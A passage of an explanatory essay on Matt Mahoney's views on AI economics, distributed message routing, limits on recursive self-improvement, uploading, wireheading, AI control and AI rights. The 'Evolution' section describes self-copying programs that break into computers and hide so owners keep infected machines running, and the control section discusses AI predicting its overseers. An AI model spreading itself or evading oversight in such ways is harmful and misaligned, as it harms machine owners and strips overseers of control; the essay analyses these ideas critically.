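Together, this and Mahoney's estimate suggest a worse outcome for workers than either his remark about jobs or his total does. Collecting a worker's knowledge is a one-time cost, and software can then copy it almost for free. The high cost of collection may protect a worker's wage for years, but once it has been paid, employers need only compare the wage with the cost of running the machine. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* argues that pay could fall below what a person needs to live on. This could happen if production depends on something scarce that investment can't quickly expand, because adding machine labor would then make each additional hour of work less valuable.

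### A network with many owners

No company or government could pay $1 quadrillion, which is more than a decade of the world's output at the 2019 level. In 2008, five years before he published that total, Mahoney had proposed dividing the work among millions of people, who would supply the knowledge and computing for their own reasons. He already believed that these would cost far more than the software. In a July 2011 discussion, he compared the plan to the World Wide Web. He said that one person had designed and written the first versions of the Web's basic standards in six weeks, and that other people had then built the Web.

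The system would consist of many specialist programs and people, and a network that carries each message to those who could use it. To the user it would look like an email or chat program without a "to" box. The programs could use any AI method, including text compression, and the market would decide which worked best. Only the protocol, the common rules for exchanging messages, would have to be right from the start, because it would be hard to change once people were using it. Mahoney called it competitive message routing. It would work roughly as follows, where a peer is any computer on the network.

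1. A user writes a message in ordinary language. The user's peer adds the time and a digital signature, which proves who sent it, and passes it to other peers.
2. A peer that receives the message discards it if it is a duplicate, or if that peer is already on the message's list of senders. This prevents endless loops as long as peers obey the rule.
3. The peer ranks the message by how useful and reliable it seems, then either drops it or caches it, meaning that it keeps a copy, and relays it.
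4. To decide where to relay it, the peer compares it with cached messages from its neighbors. A neighbor that has sent many messages about malaria will probably want another.
5. A peer with a human user displays the highest-ranked messages. The user can answer, and the reply travels in the same way.

For the comparison in step 4, Mahoney wanted peers to estimate the mutual information between messages, which is the number of bits that knowing one message saves when encoding the other. For example, if a compressor needs 500 bits to encode a message by itself but 350 bits after reading another message, the two share about 150 bits. Simple word matching would be enough to start with.

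Peers would do this work for reputation and money. If you trust X and X vouches for Y, you have some reason to trust Y, and signatures stop anyone else from posing as either of them. A peer that reliably passes on good messages gains a reputation and can then charge senders for a higher ranking, which is a form of advertising. In principle this also limits abuse, since a peer that sells high rankings for junk messages will lose the reputation that lets it charge for them.

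### How far a message gets

Mahoney claimed that a message would reach all n peers in a time proportional to log n even with a very simple strategy, in which each peer sends two copies to peers picked at random. The number of copies doubles at each step, and 2^20 is slightly more than a million, so about 20 steps seem to be enough for a network of a million peers.

But more and more copies go to peers that already have the message and discard it. If each peer sends its two copies only once, the fraction x that ever receives the message satisfies 1 − x = e^(−2x), which gives about 80%. The claim holds only if peers keep sending. If every peer that has the message sends two new copies at each step, the number of holders at first almost triples per step, and the message reaches practically all million peers after about 20 steps.

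Traffic is a bigger problem, because if each of the million peers posts one message, every peer will receive more than a million copies. Mahoney recognized that sending every message to every peer would fail as the network grew, and that peers would have to specialize and send messages only where they were likely to be wanted.

His master's thesis had tested whether targeted search of this kind could work without a central server. Mahoney (1998) simulated an index spread across an unreliable network. The index was a graph, a set of points joined by links. Each point had a position in space, so a query could move from neighbor to neighbor, getting closer to its target at each step. When a query reached a point with no closer neighbor, or ran into congestion or a broken machine, the program added links to get around the obstacle.

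In these simulations, the average work per query grew only slightly faster than log n, where n is the number of items, and the work per update slightly faster than (log n)^2. At those rates, going from a million items to a billion would at most double the work per query and triple the work per update. Mahoney judged this comparable to the Domain Name System, which looks up internet addresses, and better than web search engines. The result holds only if the number of dimensions of the space is fixed or grows no faster than log n. It is good evidence that a distributed index can be fast and robust, but it doesn't show that peers can work out what a message means or who could answer it.

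### Demski's objections

Abram Demski, an AI researcher, questioned that part in the 2011 discussion. He accepted shared information as a rough guide to what might interest someone, but said that interests depend on goals in complicated ways. If he posted an essay, he would be interested in getting back a few similar posts, but he wouldn't want hundreds and would rather see the ones by experts.

Mahoney called this a good point. He said a peer can store hundreds of similar messages in little space by compressing them, but a human reader has to spend time on every word. Peers would have to be intelligent enough to judge relevance and reliability, and competition would determine which did it best. With this answer, he conceded most of the objection. The protocol gives people a reason to solve the hard problem but doesn't include a solution, much as Mahoney's formula for passing the Turing test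 relies on a probability distribution that nobody can write down.

Demski also doubted that the design would take power from large companies. He expected people to send most messages to big general-purpose peers, which large organizations would run. Mahoney replied that search companies had an advantage because they could copy more of the internet and update their copies faster. With a distributed index, each peer would have information about some topic and about other peers with similar topics. Messages would take many paths, so nobody could block them by controlling a few machines. Large companies would keep their better reputations but lose their privileged access to content.

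Mahoney's weakest answer was to Demski's question about how the system would encourage small players. He said that anyone could join, just as anyone could start a website or a blog. But anyone could start a website in 2011, and a few companies still controlled most of what people found, which was Mahoney's own complaint. Reputation tends to concentrate control in the same way, because a trusted peer gets more messages, earns more from ranking them and can afford to become better at it.

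### Why nobody built it

The idea attracted some interest from people who wanted AI to have many owners. The P2P Foundation's entry *P2P AGI* mentions it and calls control of AGI by one organization a dystopian outcome. But Mahoney never wrote the first peer. He worked on language modeling and compression instead, and gives the cost of automating labor as the reason. This is a little puzzling, since he had designed the network so that other people would bear nearly all of that cost. The first peer would have had nobody to send messages to, though, and early users would have gained little from joining.

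A few companies then built something close to the service he had in mind, in which people say what they want without knowing which website or program to use. They used large general models instead of a market of specialists, so choosing which expert should receive a message became much less important. Researchers are still working on peer-to-peer networks in 2026, now for AI agents, but the strongest models come from a handful of companies.

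Mahoney says that in 2008 he thought mainly about performance and reliability and worried about single points of failure. By 2011 he was objecting to the power Google, Microsoft and governments had over what people could see online. In December 2025 he wrote that he now worries about a few billionaires controlling everything on the internet, "but it's too late for that now."

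## Why he doubts runaway self-improvement, and the futures he expects instead

If a fairly intelligent program could redesign itself into a far more intelligent one, nobody would need to spend $1 quadrillion. In the 1960s, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine better than people at every such activity could design a still better machine, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Mahoney doubts that a program can do this on its own, mainly because of a limit on algorithmic complexity.

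### The question he put to SL4

In June 2008, Mahoney asked SL4 for a working simulation of self-improvement. He ruled out genetic algorithms, in which agents change at random and an external fitness test determines which survive, and agents that receive outside information on how to improve. He reasoned that if people were about to achieve this kind of self-improvement, simpler agents should already be able to achieve it in a simpler world.

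In favor of runaway self-improvement, he argued that computers would match the brain's computing power within a few decades and that adding hardware is easy. Evolution had also produced a brain that is specified by only 10^7 bits of genetic information but can learn 10^9 bits, so people should be able to understand their own design. Against it, he wrote that a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity. An agent that could reliably build or test a smarter agent would already be that smart. Nobody knew how to test for an IQ above 200, and he knew of no example of self-improvement that didn't rely on evolution.

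Stuart Armstrong, another member of the list, offered a crude model in which agents start with an artificial handicap and remove it. Mahoney answered that this would count as self-improvement only if the agents could tell for themselves that the handicap was gone, and that even then they could never exceed their original level.

### A trivial program and a logarithmic limit

Three months later he announced that he had written a "(rather trivial)" self-improving program and a draft paper defining the term. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) restates the definitions. A goal is a function G that gives every possible output a score. A program has that goal if its score never falls when it gets more running time, and can always rise further. Roughly, program Q improves on program P if both have the goal and Q scores higher in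 the same time. A program is recursively self-improving if, given the input −1, it prints a program that improves on it, and that program does the same, and so on forever.

A very simple program can meet this definition. Suppose the goal is to print large numbers, and version i of a program prints i × t when given time t. With t = 1,000, version 3 prints 3,000 and version 4 prints 4,000. Given −1 instead of a time, each version prints a copy of itself with i increased by one. (This is an illustration, not Mahoney's own program.) The scores rise without limit from version to version, but nobody would call the program intelligent.

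The limit comes from asking how much information it takes to specify version n. If the program has no outside input, anyone can reproduce version n by running the first version, running what it prints, and repeating this n − 1 times. The instructions consist of the first version, the number n and a short loop, so

K(Pₙ) ≤ K(P₁) + log₂ n + smaller terms,

where K is algorithmic complexity. The millionth version can therefore gain only about 20 bits, and the trillionth about 40. By Mahoney's measure a person knows 10^9 bits. Gaining that much would take about 2^1,000,000,000 versions, a number with some 300 million digits.

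This explains two statements by Mahoney that seem to contradict each other. In 2019 he told the AGI list that he had shown recursive self-improvement in a closed environment to be impossible. In December 2025 he wrote that he had shown "even very simple programs can recursively self improve". In the 2025 statement, improvement means a rising score, which his definition allows. His proof rules out only a large gain in information, so "impossible" was too strong unless self-improvement has to mean learning a lot.

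In the discussion of the draft, Denis (2008), in *A model of RSI*, objected that a program rewriting itself is an illusion because there is no real difference between a program and its data. For example, a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi puzzle keeps a changing list of moves to make. One could regard the list as a program that rewrites itself, but the instructions that produce it stay the same. Mahoney conceded that his definitions did not distinguish a self-improving program from an ordinary program that does better with more time.

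He then gave examples of what would and would not count as self-improvement. Books on how to write books might count, as might software that helps people write software or design faster computers. Machine learning, education and evolution would not, because they use outside information or because the system's goal differs from that of the agents in it. But this distinction is hard to apply consistently, because engineers who design faster chips also use outside information when they learn a great deal from testing the previous ones.

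### Complexity and ability

Two replies in the thread Mahoney had started in June concerned his premise about complexity. Peter de Blanc proved it false as stated. His proof uses a machine that copies itself, adding one to a stored model number each time. All its descendants are different, and only finitely many machines are no more complex than the first, so at some point one of those machines must output a more complex one. This growth is very slow, and the log₂ n in Mahoney's later paper allows for it.

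Thomas McCabe's objection is stronger. He accepted a corrected version of the premise, in which an output can be no more complex than the program and its input combined, plus a small constant. But he said algorithmic complexity "isn't really what we care about", since a billion PCs take hardly more information to describe than one yet can do far more work. He added that any real device receives very complex input anyway.

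Yudkowsky took the same side in *Complexity and Intelligence*. He imagined a 400-bit program that simulates an entire universe, in which life evolves and builds a civilization of superintelligent minds. The civilization would still have a complexity of only 400 bits. It could not solve every mathematical problem, but its limits would not help anyone competing with it. The thought experiment needs an absurd amount of computing, and Yudkowsky granted that a closed program on a laptop might be much more limited in practice.

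Chess is a more practical test. One skeptical question on the LessWrong page *Why I am skeptical of an intelligence explosion* was why no program had taught itself chess from the rules alone. DeepMind's AlphaZero did so in 2017. It began with random moves, learned by playing against itself, and within a day was beating Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time. If someone could repeat the training run exactly, the code, the rules and the starting random numbers would be enough to recreate the trained network. So almost all of AlphaZero's skill came from computation, and its algorithmic complexity hardly increased.

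In 2008, Mahoney imagined two copies of an agent playing chess to the death and saw two flaws. A randomly altered copy might cheat, for instance by killing its opponent after losing its queen, and improvement would stop once the agents had solved the game. A separate program that enforces the rules prevents the cheating. Improvement does stop at perfect play, but that is far beyond any person's ability.

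Programs can also improve by becoming faster. *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* accepts that a program can't output one much more complex than itself, but points out that it can find a faster program that draws the same conclusions. This is a large gain in practice, because an answer that takes a thousand years to compute is useless.

The limit matters most for facts. A closed program cannot work out which of a shop's customers pay late, however long it runs, because nothing inside it determines the answer. Mahoney thinks this kind of knowledge will be expensive to collect, so his theorem gives some support to his cost estimate, at least for facts about particular people and places. It gives much less support to the claim that a closed program can't become extremely good at mathematics, programming or games.

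### Must a tester be as smart as the thing it tests?

Mahoney's other main premise was that an agent able to test a smarter agent would already be that smart. He knew the obvious counterexample, that some answers are hard to find but easy to check. A computer can multiply two 1,000-digit primes in a moment, but nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product. Computers can also check proofs mechanically. In 2026 AI systems proved theorems that had been open for decades, and Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step, confirmed the proofs without needing the ability to discover them.

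He answered that nobody can prove such problems hard. People believe factoring is difficult only because many have tried and failed, and he thought that choosing hard problems took as much intelligence as solving them. But a self-improving system only needs problems that it often gets wrong, which it can find by trying, rather than proof that they are hard for everyone. If the current version solves 50% of 10,000 fresh problems and a new version solves 55%, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

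Mahoney also worried that random changes would make most copies worse, and that the test would be too weak to compensate. In practice, that depends on how good the test is and how many copies the system can try. His premise is more plausible for abilities that are hard to test. His examples were winning an election and making a hit movie, where only a large crowd can judge the result.

Yampolskiy collected many other obstacles to self-improvement, including physical limits on computation and small errors that build up over generations. He also restated Mahoney's premise as a proof by contradiction. Suppose a program can't solve some problem. If it rewrites itself and then solves the problem, the rewriting was part of its solution, so it could solve the problem all along. The proof only works if time doesn't matter. A program that can't solve a problem in an hour might spend a month building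 a successor that solves it in a minute.

### AI that works on AI

In 2015 Yampolskiy knew of no working software that improved itself recursively. People disagree about whether such software exists now, partly because they define recursive self-improvement differently. METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026) notes that some people apply the term to any feedback from a model's capabilities to better models, while others reserve it for strong feedback. The programmer Willison (2026) uses it for AI systems that help train their successors. None of these definitions includes Mahoney's condition that the system receive nothing from outside.

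AI now does much of the programming at the companies that develop it. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Anthropic's model Claude had written or co-written 80% of the company's code as of May 2026, up from less than 5% before the preview release of its coding tool, Claude Code. On open-ended coding problems, which have no clear solution or test of success, Claude's success rate rose from under 20% in September 2025 to 76% in May 2026. A language model decided which problems counted as open-ended, so the exact rates may be unreliable.

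AI can write code, but human engineers still organize and direct the larger research efforts and evaluate the results. Many observers think agents are far from managing everything themselves. Anthropic itself considers it most likely that AI will keep speeding up software engineering while people stay in control of developing new models.

These figures don't contradict Mahoney's theorem, which applies only to closed systems, because AI companies keep adding data, chips and advice from their staff. They are also only weak evidence against his 2008 premise about building and testing a smarter agent, since people still direct the work and judge the results. They fit his example of software that helps people write software, but not his rule against outside information. They also make the closed case less important, since a company that wants a more capable model has no reason to cut it off from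 outside data.

His skepticism is stronger on the separate question of whether the process will run away. Even if each improvement helps produce the next, the gains can shrink. Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that makes other programs faster, applied to its own code. The first pass might speed it up by 20% and the second by 3%, and after a few more there would be nothing left to gain. If the logarithmic trend in Mahoney's benchmark also holds for research ability, steady progress requires exponentially more computing, unless better methods make up the difference.

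In *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety* (2018), Turchin accepts that returns diminish and that intelligence is hard to test, but argues that modest improvements to hardware, learning and code could together produce a mild superintelligence. If three independent improvements each doubled a system's speed, it would run eight times as fast. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, points to shortages of data and computing power as obstacles to faster progress. Claude's gains on open-ended coding problems cover only eight months and one important skill, and they don't show how much of the improvement the models themselves caused.

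### Evolution, uploading and wireheading

Mahoney thinks open-ended improvement has to be experimental, because a program cannot fully predict a more complex successor and so must try variants and see which survive. On the AGI list he described how this might begin by accident. A program that understands software well enough to find security flaws would also understand it well enough to alter itself. Someone could set it to break into computers and copy itself with small changes, and the copies that spread and hid best would become more common.

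He compared this with SQL Slammer, a 376-byte worm that doubled in number about every eight seconds and saturated the internet in ten minutes. Slammer could not change, so it died out once administrators patched the flaw it used. A worm that kept changing would be harder to remove. He expected the most successful worms to leave infected machines usable so that owners would not switch them off, much as successful parasites keep their hosts alive.

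Evolution avoids the logarithmic limit because the environment tests each copy. If one copy in 1,024 survives each generation, selection can supply up to 10 bits of information about what works, so a million generations could supply up to 10 million bits. A sealed program would gain about 20 bits over the same number of generations. But nobody chooses evolution's goal, and selection favors whatever copies itself, whether or not it is useful to people.

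Uploading would put human minds into the same competition. It usually means scanning a brain and running a copy on a computer, which could have more memory or a faster processor. Mahoney treats an upload as a program that predicts what a particular person would do and then does it, which makes it closely related to a language model of one person. If the predictions are good enough, friends could not tell the program from the original, but that would not settle whether the person had survived, because a good copy would claim to be the original either way.

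An upload with access to its own code could also change what it enjoys. This leads to wireheading, or obtaining pleasure or reward directly, without the achievements that normally bring it. Mahoney argues that a perfectly satisfied mind would have no reason to think or perceive anything, since any change would make things worse, and that such a state is hard to tell from death. Yampolskiy also expects sufficiently capable self-improving machines to wirehead. But the argument assumes that a mind wants the feeling of reward above all. Someone who wants their children to be safe may refuse a device that only makes them believe it. Competition would also work against wireheading, because minds that stop acting lose out to those that don't.

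### Control, pain and rights

In his 2025 essay, Mahoney rejects the idea of a moment at which AI passes human intelligence and takes over its own design. He writes that intelligence is not "a point on a line", and that computers have long beaten people on some tests and lost on others. That is right about intelligence in general, but the argument for an explosion only requires a machine that is better than people at AI research, which is a much narrower threshold.

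He still accepts another part of the older argument, that nobody could control a much more intelligent AI, because control requires prediction and prediction measures intelligence. He has supported this with a 2006 theorem by the AI researcher Shane Legg, which he summarizes as a proof that an agent can't predict a system of greater algorithmic complexity. That overstates the theorem, which shows that no simple predictor can learn to predict every complex sequence. A simple predictor can still learn some of them, such as a million random bits followed by endless zeros, where a program that always guesses zero is right every time once the random bits end.

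Control also requires people to predict only the behavior that matters to them. A chess player can't foresee a stronger program's moves but can be confident that it won't empty a bank account, because it has no access to one. There is less reason for such confidence when an AI has access to more things or can predict how its overseers will respond. Mahoney's claim is a good reason to worry about a very capable system with broad powers, but it doesn't prove that every such system is uncontrollable.

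He also considered how people would treat machines that seem to have feelings. In 2007 he wrote autobliss, a tiny program that learns a simple logic function from rewards and punishments. He argued that programs this simple can pass all the tests people use to decide whether animals feel pleasure and pain. They can pass the basic test, which is whether an animal repeats what brought a reward and avoids what brought a punishment. But biologists also look at whether an injured animal guards its wound or gives something up to get a painkiller, and autobliss can't do either because it has no body and nothing to give up.

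Mahoney proposed a way to put a number on such feelings. If a reward or punishment R changes an agent's state from S₁ to S₂, its strength can be no greater than the number of bits needed to describe the change:

|R| ≤ K(S₂|S₁).

Mahoney noted that people under anesthesia feel no pain and form no memories, while children learn faster than adults and react more strongly. A person can learn about 10^9 bits and autobliss about 100, so by this measure the program feels one ten-millionth as much. This calculation treats an upper limit as an estimate. Memorizing a page of a phone book probably changes a brain by more bits than stubbing a toe does, but it hurts less. Another member of the list objected that a number that alters behavior is no more an emotion than a minus sign in a calculation. Mahoney made no claim about whether hurting programs or animals is wrong.

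He was much firmer about legal rights for AI, which he thinks would be disastrous because an AI that appears conscious could use people's empathy to get whatever its owner had programmed it to want. He says developers train chatbots to deny having feelings, "as they should". DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman similarly argues in *We mustn't let AI hack our empathy circuits* that AI agents should have no more rights than his laptop, and that developers should remove the illusion of consciousness from their products.

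Trained denials are poor evidence. Psychiatric Times' *Do Chatbots Have Rights?* points out that the AI industry has strong incentives to teach chatbots to give them. Robert Long, a philosopher who directs the AI welfare group Eleos AI Research, accepts that models' reports about themselves deserve suspicion. According to *The AI welfare movement's uncertainty principle*, he still thinks it is worth asking models how they feel, and his group has interviewed Claude for Anthropic. Pressed for a number in Asterisk's *Are AIs People?*, he gave 5% for the present and 40% by 2030. If an AI might be able to suffer, training it to deny this would not reduce any suffering and would make it harder to detect.

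Defenders of AI welfare can also argue for protecting AIs without giving them power. Laws against cruelty protect dogs without letting them own property or vote, and similar laws for AI would give its owner little to exploit. Mahoney's objection is strongest against rights that confer power. *Consider granting AIs freedom* argues for some of those rights, such as self-ownership and the ability to make contracts, as a way to reduce the danger from AIs whose goals conflict with people's. The right to trade may give an AI a reason to cooperate if it pursues its own goals, but if it pursues its owner's, as Mahoney assumes, that right mostly gives the owner more power.

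### The world of the 2025 essay

By December 2025 Mahoney thought he and others had focused on the wrong risks. He now expects AI to "kill us by giving us everything we want". He predicts that most people will live alone in smart homes with robotic pets and lovers, and that AI will make music, games and videos for each person individually. People will lose the skills they need to talk to each other, and will stop having children.

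This differs from wireheading in that the machines grant every wish except happiness. Under his 2007 formula, pleasure can't exceed what a person learns from an experience, which suggests that a life in which every wish predictably comes true would bring little pleasure. But a machine able to make endless new games could presumably keep its owner learning. In the essay, he doesn't consider whether people who became unhappy this way might ask for something else, such as company.

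Many of his other forecasts are optimistic. He expects border controls to disappear over the next century, Africa to eradicate malaria, and mass surveillance to make armies obsolete. He also expects governments to abolish prisons, and thinks homes won't need kitchens because delivered meals will be cheaper. Few of these predictions have firm dates, so it would be hard to show that any had failed.

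Mahoney expects the world's population to peak at 9 billion by the middle of the century and then decline rapidly. In 2024, the United Nations projected that it would reach about 9.7 billion in 2050, peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s, and fall slowly to 10.2 billion in 2100. Mahoney's forecast is closer to the UN's low-fertility scenario, in which women have on average half a child fewer than in the main projection, so it is possible but well outside what the UN considers most likely.

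AI also can't explain most of the decline in births so far, because nearly all of it happened before anyone had an AI companion. The world average fell from about five children per woman in the 1960s to about 2.25 in 2024. For Mahoney to be right about the cause as well as the numbers, AI would have to speed up a trend that began with other causes, such as contraception, schooling and city life.

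Despite his opening line, he ends by saying that he can't tell whether AI will end humanity. A small part of the population may reject modern technology and keep having children, which he calls simply what evolution does. Such growth is arithmetically possible, since a group of one million that doubled every 25 years would pass one billion in 250 years. But the group would have to keep most of its children from leaving for the smart homes, and it would need land and safety in a world that other people's machines largely ran.
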